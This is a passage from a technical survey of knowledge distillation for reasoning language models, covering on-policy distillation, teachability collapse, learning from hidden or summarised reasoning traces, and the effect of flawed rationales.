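Such a student may learn mostly the teacher's style. Li, Yue and colleagues checked which tokens training had made more or less likely, and the biggest changes were in words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". A student can learn to write "wait" without learning when a step needs rechecking. Background knowledge probably matters too, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics had a much smaller gap than a general model of the same size.

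Their remedy, Mix Distillation, combines one part long traces with four parts short ones. A Qwen student with 3 billion parameters then averaged 45.9%, compared with 43.4% on short traces alone and 40.3% on long ones alone. Its answers averaged 1,249 tokens. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportions gave 45.8%. The ratio was the best of several tried on these same benchmarks, so the scores may be slightly inflated. All the tasks were mathematical.

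### Accuracy and fit

The best source of rationales can also differ between students of similar size. In *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2025) had language models read transcripts of people describing a picture and judge which speakers were cognitively impaired. Three small students received rationales as part of worked examples in their prompts, without training on them. The student itself, GPT-4o or a 405-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the rationales. The paper reports performance as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses impaired speakers or flags healthy ones.

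On the 50 speakers used for tuning, the 405-billion-parameter model's rationales produced the largest gains for all three students. On the 71 test speakers, only Llama 8B still did best with those rationales (0.78 in the results section, 0.76 in the abstract). Ministral 8B did best with GPT-4o's rationales (0.72), and Llama 3B, the smallest student, did best with its own (0.66).

Llama 3B scored 0.73 when the worked examples had no rationales. Rationales from every source lowered its score, and its own lowered it least, so the result doesn't show that a small model understands its own explanations best. Ministral 8B also scored 0.73 without rationales. With 71 speakers, a few different verdicts could change the ranking of the sources, and Taherinezhad and colleagues advise caution about these differences.

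*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) provides a more controlled test, using a very artificial task. The task places items on a grid and divides them into categories by position. The teacher reveals one labeled item per category, and a simulated student gives every other item the label of its nearest revealed neighbor. The experimenters can make the teacher less accurate by corrupting its labels. Separately, they can shuffle its grid so that different items are close together than on the student's grid. A teacher with a shuffled grid may choose an item that is in the middle of a category on its own grid but on a border on the student's. The label is correct, but the student uses it to mislabel other items.

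Some simulated students learned more from an error-prone teacher with a similar grid than from an accurate one with a different grid. In an experiment with 480 people, an error-free teacher with an alignment of 0.3 produced about the same results as one with a 40% error rate and an alignment of 0.8. Sucholutsky and colleagues varied the error rates only in the later analysis, and the simulated students can't revise their grids as they learn. Still, alignment can make up for a lot of error in this task, which makes it less surprising that strong students have gained from weak teachers' traces. Simulated teachers could also tailor their examples to one student, but this worked less well as the class grew.

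### Continuing from the student's own mistakes

Off-policy training has another weakness, even with a well-matched teacher. The student trains on the teacher's prefixes (the text so far) but has to continue its own when it answers. Suppose the student starts the problem about Jesse's carpet by writing "The area is 11 + 15 = 26". A competent teacher never writes this, so the training data has no example of what should come next, such as noticing that adding two sides can't give an area. The student has to continue from text unlike anything it trained on, which makes another mistake more likely.

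The risk grows with the length of the solution. If the student has a 1% chance at each step of reaching a situation that the teacher's solutions don't cover, it has an 82% chance of avoiding one for 20 steps, but only a 13% chance of avoiding one for 200. This exaggerates the danger, because many departures are harmless and the teacher's long traces contain some corrections. But the teacher is correcting its own mistakes, which may differ from the student's.

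Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares off-policy training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions a beginner rarely reaches. It compares reinforcement learning to playing alone and finding out only who won. A coach who graded each of the beginner's own moves would be better than either.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes a solution and the teacher scores every token of it. At position t, let p_t be the student's distribution over the next token and q_t the teacher's. Both depend on the question x and the student's own text ŷ up to that point. Training minimizes

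$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;\hat y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\right],\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)=\sum_v p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

where v runs over the vocabulary. This is the reverse KL divergence, with the student's distribution first. Off-policy training minimizes the forward version, with the teacher's first. The order matters when the student is too small to copy everything the teacher does. Suppose the teacher solves a problem by algebra half the time and by drawing a diagram the other half. The forward divergence penalizes the student for neglecting either method, so it may learn both badly. The reverse divergence penalizes it for writing things the teacher would be unlikely to write, so it can settle on algebra and do that well.

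Summing over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory. Most implementations use only the token that the student wrote and give it the score

$$A_t=\log q_t(\hat y_t)-\log p_t(\hat y_t)$$

A_t is positive if the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student did. The average of −A_t over the tokens the student might write equals the reverse KL divergence at that position. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that estimating this divergence from the single token the student wrote works about as well as calculating it over the student's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens.

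The training loop of Thinking Machines Lab has four steps:

1. The student writes several solutions to each question in a batch.
2. The teacher reads them in a single pass and returns the probability it would have given each token. It writes nothing itself.
3. A program computes A_t for every token.
4. An update raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. The updated student then writes new solutions, and the loop repeats.

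No step needs an answer key or a finished solution. Each token's update depends only on that token's score, not on the tokens it leads to.

For a two-token example, suppose the student has written "The area is 11" and continues with "+" and then "15".

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score A_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.60 | 0.01 | −4.09 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

The plus sign receives a heavy penalty of 4.09. If the only alternative was "×", to which the student gave a probability of 0.40 and the teacher 0.99, writing it would have earned +0.91. The reverse KL divergence at this position would then be 0.60 × 4.09 − 0.40 × 0.91, or about 2.09.

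The second token gets a slightly positive score even though "11 + 15" leads to a wrong answer, because "15" is the sensible continuation of "11 +". Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer would penalize both tokens equally. In a real example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student with 4 billion parameters treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, ignoring that ice melts. The teacher gives the largest penalties to tokens that begin a wrong line of reasoning. It doesn't penalize the wrong final answer, since that follows from everything before it.

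### Gains and costs

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested on-policy distillation on a Qwen3 student with 8 billion parameters. Off-policy training on solutions to 400,000 prompts first brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. From the trend in the off-policy run, the company estimated that reaching 70% with off-policy training alone would take about 2 million prompts. By that estimate, on-policy distillation needed 9 times less computation if the teacher-written solutions already exist, and about 30 times less if the teacher still has to write them. Both ratios depend on extrapolation because no one ran the larger off-policy experiment.

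According to a footnote, the experiment's cost estimate assumes a teacher with 32 billion parameters, but the company used one with 8 billion because it gave slightly better results.

Alibaba's Qwen team, whose results prompted this work, had reported a similar reduction in computation. Reinforcement learning raised an off-policy student's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point reached 74.4% in about 1,800. In another test, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach the original. The student matched its teacher with 50 to 100 times less computation than the reinforcement learning had taken. This is a fair measure of the computation needed to pass on an ability, but it excludes what the teacher needed to acquire it.

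The student also needs to write useful tokens at least occasionally from the start, because the teacher scores only the tokens the student writes. If the student almost never writes "×", the teacher has almost no chance to reward that choice. This is one reason developers usually begin with off-policy training, which can introduce tokens and methods the student would not have tried.

### When a stronger teacher has nothing to add

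A stronger teacher may not help even when the student does the writing. Li, Zuo and colleagues took the 1.5-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek-AI had trained on R1's traces and tried two teachers. One was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek-AI had trained on the same kind of data. The other was JustRL-1.5B, a copy of the student trained further with reinforcement learning. The 7-billion model was slightly better at mathematics, but the student learned nothing useful from it. With JustRL as the teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and JustRL.

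They then swapped the roles and used JustRL as the student. JustRL lost the gains from its reinforcement learning when it was trained with the 7-billion-parameter teacher, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than it did. It fell to about the same level when the teacher was the weaker model it had started from. Apparently the two teachers gave nearly the same probabilities to the text that JustRL wrote, despite the difference in their test scores. On-policy distillation makes a student's output more like its teacher's, whether or not the teacher's is better.

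The 7-billion-parameter sibling became a much better teacher for the 1.5-billion-parameter student after more reinforcement learning, so its size was not the obstacle. Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that the teacher and student should reason in compatible ways, and that the teacher should have learned something that the student's training did not include. They measure compatibility by how often the two models' most likely next tokens match. In successful runs, the overlap in likely tokens rose from 72% to over 91%, while in failing runs it hardly changed.

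The failing teacher still tended to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Given a random correct solution and a random incorrect one from the student, the 7-billion-parameter teacher gives the correct one the higher average score about 75% of the time, compared with about 73% for JustRL. The failing teacher's feedback therefore contained information about the whole solution that token-by-token training couldn't use. Li, Zuo and colleagues suspect that its scores at different tokens pushed the student in conflicting directions and cancelled out, but they have not tested this.

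When the two models reason differently, it can help to train the student off-policy first, on solutions the teacher wrote. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher and an untuned 1.7-billion-parameter student, fine-tuning on 200,000 of the teacher's solutions before on-policy distillation gave clearly better final results than on-policy distillation alone.

### Local teachability collapse

Long solutions also make a stronger teacher harder to learn from. Li, Zuo and colleagues cut off the student's solutions partway and had the teacher finish them. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, it was only 2 points higher. The experiment used only solutions longer than 16,000 tokens, and the student had presumably gone wrong in many of them. But if the teacher can't reach the right answer from such a solution,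 its next-token predictions are probably not much use to the student either.

*Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem called local teachability collapse, in which the teacher distinguishes less and less sharply between possible next tokens as a solution goes on. With a Qwen3 student of 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher of 30 billion, the average score late in the student's solutions was still about −0.3, so the two models still disagreed, but the scores varied much less from token to token. A student learns nothing on average from identical scores, because its probabilities must add up to 1 and it can't make every option less likely at once.

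To detect the collapse, they take the student's four likeliest next tokens at each position and compare the teacher's probabilities for its two favorites among them, a⁽¹⁾ and a⁽²⁾:

$$M_t=\log q_t(a^{(1)})-\log q_t(a^{(2)})$$

If the teacher gives "×" a probability of 0.90 and "+" a probability of 0.01, the margin is 4.5. If it gives two tokens probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, the margin is about 0.12, and the student would learn little from the choice between them.

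The rule averages the margin within each sentence and takes S_i = log(1 + average margin) for sentence i. It then compares two descriptions of the sequence. In one, S_i fluctuates around a single level throughout. In the other, it drops to a lower level after some sentence τ. Each description gets a score from the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and charges for extra parameters:

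$$\mathrm{BIC}_0=n\log\frac{\mathrm{RSS}_0}{n}+\log n,\qquad \mathrm{BIC}_1(\tau)=n\log\frac{\mathrm{RSS}_1(\tau)}{n}+3\log n$$

Here n is the number of sentences, and RSS is the sum of squared distances between the sentences' values and the level or levels fitted to them. Supervision stops at the best τ if BIC₁ is lower than BIC₀. For a 40-sentence solution, adding the drop must reduce the squared error by at least 17%. If no drop qualifies, the teacher's scores apply to the whole solution. Otherwise training excludes everything after τ and scales up the earlier scores to keep the total weight the same.

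The drop often comes early, at a median of 13% of the way through the solutions where the rule found one. In one example, the student works out why a limit is zero, then spends pages restating and questioning the argument.

The table shows average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks. The teacher's was 62.2%.

| Student | Before training | Scores on whole solution | Scores on first 2,048 tokens | Scores until the drop |
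|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.9 | 36.8 | 39.3 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 32.5 | 51.6 | 52.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.8 | 53.1 | 54.7 | 55.2 |

Stopping at the drop improved on full supervision by 3.3 points for the smallest student, 2.3 for the middle one and 2.1 for the largest. Much of this gain came simply from stopping early, since a fixed cutoff of 2,048 tokens gave the smallest student 2.5 of its 3.3 points. When Liu and colleagues kept the same stopping points but assigned them to solutions at random, that student reached only 38.0%, so where each solution is cut does seem to matter. However, a fixed cutoff is simpler and nearly as good, and their rule doesn't reduce how much the student writes, because the student must complete a solution before the rule can find the drop.

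Training can apparently ignore many more tokens than those at the ends of solutions. In *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, Bouyarmane (2026) used on-policy distillation but scored only one or two tokens per solution, about 0.05% of the total. This matched or beat scoring every token in most of nine pairings of teacher and student. That would make sense if most tokens are like the "15" in the carpet example and only a few are like the plus sign.

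### Teachers that hide their probabilities

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for each token the student writes, and comparing the two models' full probability distributions generally requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. But many of the strongest teachers return only text. Developers can train a large open model to imitate such a teacher and use that model's probabilities instead, but this is expensive.

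Lim, Kim and colleagues, in *GrayKD* (2026), use the teacher's rationales to get useful probabilities out of the student itself. GPT-4o-mini, the teacher, writes up to three rationales for each training question with the answer in front of it, and each new rationale is supposed to add something to the earlier ones. The student, a model with 360 million parameters, then runs in two modes. In teacher mode, an added network turns the rationales into features e, and the student's own features h are used to look up the relevant parts:

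$$h'=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{h\,e^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)e$$

The softmax turns the matches between h and e into weights that add up to 1, and d_k is the length of the feature lists being compared. The student's usual output layer converts h′ into probabilities for the next token. In student mode, the same model gets no rationale and trains to produce those same probabilities. In the problem about Jesse's carpet, a model given the rule that area is length times width should assign a high probability to "×" after "11", and in student mode it learns to do so without the rule. After training, developers can discard the extra network.

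The two modes train together, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\lambda_1)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p^{T}_{\tau}\,\|\,p^{S}_{\tau}\right)$$

The first term trains teacher mode to predict the reference answers, some of which come from GPT-4o-mini. The second uses the forward divergence to make student mode's distribution p^S match teacher mode's p^T, both softened with a temperature τ as in Hinton and colleagues' method. The best weight λ₁ was 0.4. Because the training answers are fixed, GrayKD doesn't address the student's unfamiliar prefixes. But it does avoid the difference in tokens, because both distributions come from the student's own network.

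Lim and colleagues describe the result as an approximation of GPT-4o-mini's distribution, but the predictions come from the small model after it is given a good hint. The experiments test whether these predictions are useful for training. On five sets of instructions, the student trained with GrayKD averaged 27.64 on Rouge-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference. Training directly on GPT-4o-mini's text gave 23.59. The best competing method reached 26.44, but it needed an imitation teacher with 1.7 billion parameters. It used 2.06 billion parameters in total, compared with GrayKD's 610 million. Repeating one rationale three times, instead of using varied ones, lowered GrayKD's score to 26.50.

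Rouge-L doesn't measure whether an answer is true or even coherent. When asked whether dinosaurs had lips, the GrayKD student said yes, then added that they may not have had lips like ours but could have had a thin skin covering their lips. Lim and colleagues judged this answer the most persuasive of those they compared.

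## How much of the teacher's reasoning does the student need to see?

GPT-4o-mini wrote GrayKD's rationales on request, but reasoning traces are harder to get. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that GPT, Claude and Gemini models return only summaries of their reasoning. A developer who wants to learn from these models has their answers, the summaries and, if a model works as an agent, its actions.

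The companies withhold traces largely to stop others from copying their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes the trace as the model's internal record for working through a task, which can contain information missing from the answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that someone who copies a model's abilities may leave out its safeguards. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that ordinary customers pay for the hidden tokens, and that a trace often gives the first sign that an autonomous process is going wrong.

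How well this protects a model depends on how much a student can learn from the trace that it couldn't learn from everything else.

### Rationales after the answer

In 2024 there was already some reason to doubt that students learn by following the teacher's reasoning. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) gave a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model multiple-choice questions with the correct answers and had it write short rationales. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster, the rationale was that bodybuilders are usually stronger. They then trained three small student models on the rationales and answers, with the rationale either before or after the answer.

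Write x for the question, r for the rationale and a for the answer. The losses for the two orders are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{before}}=-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,r),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{after}}=-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,a)$$

A student trained to give its answer before the rationale can stop after the answer at test time. The rationale can then help only through training, as in Hsieh and colleagues' two-task method.

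The table shows accuracy in percent on CommonSenseQA. For the last two rows, Wadhwa and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each rationale into a meaningless order.

| Training text | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.6 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
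| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.6 | 72.2 | 71.1 |

All three students did better on all three datasets when the answer came before the rationale, and shuffling the rationale made little difference in that order. When the rationale came first, shuffling it sharply lowered accuracy because the student had to produce the scrambled text before it could answer. On QuaRel, where each question has two options, students trained this way scored between 21% and 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so they must often have failed to give a valid answer.

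The choice of words still mattered. Wadhwa and colleagues kept only the 15 tokens of each rationale that contributed most to the answer, according to an attribution method, and placed them after the answer. GPT-2 trained this way scored 71.3% on QuaRel, compared with 71.0% with full rationales and 59.1% with none. It scored 67.1% with words that people had picked as important. With 15 words chosen for their similarity in meaning to the answer, it scored 59.9%, barely more than with no rationale.

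For these questions, the rationale seems to work as a more informative label. The words "bodybuilder", "strength" and "faster" show the student which facts connect the question to the answer, whatever order they appear in. But these questions depend on only one or two associations. For Jesse's carpet, a student that has learned to associate "area" with "×" still has to get from 11, 15 and 16 to 149, and it can't work this out in writing if it answers first. The students were also ordinary language models that didn't usually reason at length before answering.

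### Actions with an empty reasoning block

Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, asked a similar question about reasoning models that act as agents. In each turn, an agent writes its reasoning in a marked block, takes an action such as running code, and sees the result. *CoT-Proxy* uses two benchmarks: AppWorld, where the agent operates simulated everyday apps for a user, and SWE-bench Verified, where it fixes reported problems in real software projects.

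Kopiczko and colleagues first recorded a teacher at work on separate training tasks, then trained each student on one of three versions of the recordings. In the full version, the reasoning block contains the teacher's original reasoning. In the action-only version, the block is empty and the student learns to predict just the action. The third version also has an empty block, but places a summary of the teacher's reasoning, called a CoT-proxy, between the block and the action. An open teacher wrote its own summaries, condensing each turn's reasoning into at most two sentences. On AppWorld, these summaries averaged 26 tokens, compared with 124 for the original reasoning.

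Fine-tuning on a narrow task can damage a student's other abilities. To limit this, they had the student answer 1,000 prompts about mathematics, chat and instruction following before training began, and mixed these saved answers into the training. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid h_i)+\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{R}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{init}}(\cdot\mid h_i)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_i)\right)$$

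The first sum is the usual cross-entropy on the teacher's tokens, where h_i is the text so far and y_i is the next token. The second sum uses the student's own saved answers to compare its current probabilities with those it had before training, π_init. Suppose the student originally gave "Wait" a probability of 0.30 in a mathematics answer, and training on apps has lowered it to 0.05. If we group all other tokens together, the penalty is about 0.32, and it falls to zero if the student returns to its old probability. Neither term needs the teacher's probabilities, so the method works with a closed teacher.

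With this penalty, a student trained on full traces scored 74.2% on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, close to its original 74.7%. Without the penalty, the score fell to 68.9%. However, the saved answers have to come from outside the task. When Kopiczko and colleagues took them from the untrained student's attempts at AppWorld, the penalty also preserved the student's original behavior on that task, and the action-only student learned nothing.

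The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The open teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, is smaller than one of its students but newer and far more successful. The closed teacher is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, whose interface returns the summaries used here.

| Benchmark | Student | Teacher | Before training | Actions only | Actions and summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Qwen3 4B | Open (60.7) | 7.3 | 17.9 | 34.5 | 29.2 |
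| AppWorld | Qwen3 32B | Open (60.7) | 11.5 | 25.4 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| AppWorld | Qwen3 4B | Closed (89.3) | 7.3 | 35.1 | 48.2 | – |
| AppWorld | Qwen3 32B | Closed (89.3) | 11.5 | 44.4 | 59.1 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3 4B | Open (69.3) | 2.7 | 5.5 | 15.1 | 3.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3 32B | Open (69.3) | 5.8 | 14.3 | 21.7 | 21.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3 4B | Closed (88.2) | 2.7 | 18.0 | 27.8 | – |
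| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3 32B | Closed (88.2) | 5.8 | 27.8 | 35.2 | – |

Actions alone improved every student. Full traces clearly beat actions alone in two of the four comparisons, and the other two showed no significant difference. Summaries had the highest average everywhere, but their lead over full traces was significant only for the small student on SWE-bench Verified. The safer conclusion is that summaries did at least as well as full traces here.

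On AppWorld, the small student learned about as much from the closed teacher's actions alone as from the open teacher's actions and summaries together, so a better teacher made up for the missing reasoning. The SWE-bench results can't support the same comparison, because the closed teacher's students trained on 2,970 successful recordings and the open teacher's on 250 that weren't filtered for success. The closed-teacher results on that benchmark also come from single runs.

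### How an agent that reasons learns from examples without reasoning

All of these students reasoned before each action at test time, although two of the three versions had shown them only empty reasoning blocks. Kopiczko and colleagues left the empty block out of the loss, so their students were not trained to produce one. At test time, the program supplies the marker that opens the block and the student fills it in. In Crusoe's *Preserving the trace*, a version of the same 4-billion-parameter student never wrote any reasoning after it was fine-tuned on answers to a customer-support task. There, the empty block was part of the text the student had to predict.

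The lessons about actions may carry over to reasoning because the student uses the same parameters for both. Suppose the teacher usually looks up an app's documentation before using the app. Training makes the student more likely to do the same, and presumably also more likely to think "I should check the documentation." This explanation is plausible, but Kopiczko and colleagues did not test it directly. They did find that the penalty on saved answers isn't essential to the transfer, since the small student's score on AppWorld doubled to 14.3% with actions alone and no penalty.

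The students mostly kept their original style of reasoning unless they were trained on full traces. Before training, the small student began its reasoning with "Okay" in the first two turns of every AppWorld task. It still did so after training on actions alone, and did so 86% of the time after training on summaries. After training on full traces, it used the teacher's opening, "The user wants", 85% of the time.

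Training on full traces also shortened the student's reasoning in the first turn of a task, from a median of about 4,700 tokens to fewer than 200. The student trained only on actions still wrote about 4,600. Brief thoughts may be enough for the teacher, which solves most of these tasks, but a weaker student that imitates them may lose planning it needs. This could explain why full traces were never the best option, although the students trained on summaries also wrote much less than before.

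The students still depended on reasoning. When Kopiczko and colleagues forced the larger summary-trained student to leave its reasoning block empty on SWE-bench Verified, its score fell from 21.7% to 5.1%, barely above the untrained model's 4.2% under the same restriction. This is surprising, since the block had been empty throughout training. Apparently the student had learned what kinds of steps to take but still had to work out each particular step in writing.

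The small student never produced the summaries in its output on AppWorld, so they must have helped through training alone, as Wadhwa and colleagues' rationales did when placed after the answer. Their content mattered, because when Kopiczko and colleagues attached each summary to a randomly chosen turn, the small student's score fell from 34.5% to 23.0% on AppWorld and from 15.1% to 3.7% on SWE-bench Verified. This is compatible with the earlier shuffling result, since Wadhwa and colleagues scrambled the words within a rationale but left them with the right question, whereas the misplaced summaries described the wrong step.

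The summary's position also mattered. When the same summary was placed inside the reasoning block, where the student learned to write it as its own reasoning, the student scored only 23.4% on AppWorld, lower than with full traces. With the closed teacher, moving the summary inside the block lowered the score from 48.2% to 33.9%. A two-sentence summary can describe a decision well but be a poor example of the reasoning needed to reach it.

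Even an invented explanation of the teacher's action can help the student. In one test, the annotating model saw the task, the latest result and the teacher's action, but none of the teacher's reasoning, and wrote an explanation of the action. The small student trained on these explanations reached 29.0% on AppWorld, about two thirds of the way from its score with actions alone to its score with summaries of the teacher's real reasoning. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites the opposite result for problems with checkable reasoning, where rationales written to fit a known correct answer can make distillation worse. Perhaps invented explanations work better for agents because an action needs only a plausible purpose, while every step of a proof must be correct.

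So the student's success does depend on its own reasoning, but it gets most of this ability from its earlier training. The teacher's actions and summaries mainly teach it where to direct that reasoning. This requires a student like Qwen3, which could already reason at length. Magister and colleagues' T5 would have had little reasoning of its own to fill the empty block.

### When exact traces teach more

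OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published four days before CoT-Proxy, argues that exact traces are worth protecting because students learn more from them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the experiment. The teacher, a model of OpenAI's Astra class, worked on coding and defensive security tasks. Two students started from the same model. One trained on the summaries users see and the other on the full traces, and both then had light reinforcement learning. The table shows their scores in percent on two security benchmarks. The larger reasoning budget is about 520,000 tokens, in a weighted count, and the smaller is about 16,000.

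| Benchmark | Stage | Reasoning budget | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Larger | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | Larger | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench | After | Smaller | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | Larger | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | Larger | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Students trained on full traces did best on both benchmarks when they could reason at length. This result comes from one student model and one training procedure, which OpenAI plans to vary. The company has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but it also reported that the result reversed at the smaller reasoning budget, which weakens its case.

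Javaheri and colleagues found in September 2026 that, after reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student had gained about as much in mathematics from approximate reasoning traces as from exact ones.

The amount of reasoning involved could explain much of the disagreement. Kopiczko and colleagues' open teacher averaged about 100 tokens of reasoning per turn, so a summary lost little, and their students could write at most 8,192 tokens per turn. OpenAI's full-trace student did best with a budget of hundreds of thousands of tokens. A summary may include the flaw the teacher suspected but leave out the failed attempts and checks that led there. Those details would help a student with enough tokens to try many approaches but hinder one with too few, which fits the reversal on ExploitBench. The match is only rough because the two experiments' budgets are counted differently.

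The summaries may also have served different purposes in training. In CoT-Proxy, students trained on summaries did better than those trained on full traces, but moving the summary into the reasoning block was enough to make them do worse. If OpenAI's student learned to write summaries as its own reasoning, that might partly explain its lower scores, and a student trained with an empty reasoning block might have done better.

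Later training also affects the difference, but doesn't always erase it. Kopiczko and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's experiment, the light round of reinforcement learning narrowed the gap on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 points to 7.8, but widened it on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on, and even a small student has some in school and competition mathematics. Successes are rarer on harder security tasks, so the quality of the original traces may matter for longer there.

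To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train the same student on exact traces, on summaries outside the reasoning block, and on actions alone. They would repeat the comparison at several reasoning budgets, both before and after reinforcement learning. Only the companies that hold the traces can run this experiment with the strongest closed models as teachers. But the 4-billion-parameter student's score on AppWorld rose from 7.3% to 48.2% when it learned from GPT-5.6 Luna output that any customer receives.

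## What happens when training rationales contain mistakes?

Even when developers filter a teacher's rationales by final answer, the student can still train on errors that cancel out.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, print a real example. The question is whether the writer Sam Harris worships the god Shiva, and the correct answer is no. A teacher with 20 billion parameters gave these reasons:

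1. Harris is a Hindu.
2. Shiva is a Hindu god.
3. Therefore, Harris does not worship Shiva.

The first line is false, because Harris is an atheist. The first two lines suggest the answer is yes, so the third line's "no" doesn't follow from them, but it matches the answer key. Training on this text makes the student more likely to call Harris a Hindu and to write "not" after premises that support the opposite conclusion. If the student later gets the same question about a practicing Hindu, the premise will be true and the bad inference will produce a wrong answer.

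Unsound rationales pass a check on the final answer more often when answers are easy to guess. Suppose a teacher reasons soundly on 60 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 40. If the questions are yes-or-no, about 20 guesses are right, so 20 of the 80 rationales that pass are unsound. With four options, it is 10 of 70. With open-ended numerical answers, a guess almost never passes. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) saw this pattern in *Learning from Committee*, where their teachers' faulty rationales rarely reached the right answer in mathematics but sometimes did in multiple-choice questions. Unsound rationales may pass more often in competition mathematics, where Mang and colleagues suspect that models sometimes remember answers they can't derive.

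In *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model predict whether a language has a certain feature, such as consonants made with both lips. The prompt listed the feature's value in related and neighboring languages. The model wrote a rationale of up to two sentences and then its prediction. Five annotators checked 180 of the rationales against the evidence in the prompt.

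In 30 cases, most annotators found the rationale flawed, but the prediction was still right in 26. In 30 randomly chosen cases where no annotator found a flaw, the prediction was right in 29. If these 60 cases were training data, keeping only those with right predictions would lower the share of flawed rationales from 50% to just 47%.

Some of the flaws are mild. For the language Anuta, the rationale cited neighbors that lack the feature but omitted that the geographically nearest language with a recorded value has it. Eight of the 30 flawed rationales consisted only of "Insufficient direct evidence". The annotators agreed only moderately. In nearly all of these cases the language lacked the feature, which made the right answer easier to get. The study shows that the filter misses flaws, but it doesn't show that the flaws do harm, because nobody trained a student on these rationales.

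### Traces damaged on purpose

Several teams have measured the harm by training student models on faulty text. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, started with 4,618 correct traces that QwQ-32B-Preview wrote for mathematics problems. They damaged the traces in various ways and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The accuracies below are averages in percent over four mathematics benchmarks.

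| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 |
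| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 44.5 |

Training on traces that ended in wrong answers gave the student about three quarters of the benefit of training on correct ones. Most of the 3.2-point difference between the two comes from AIME 2024, where the student solved 9 of the 30 problems instead of 12. Changing the order of the steps did far more damage, even though each step was sound. After training on shuffled steps, the student began more than 92% of its answers with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before it had anything to reconsider.

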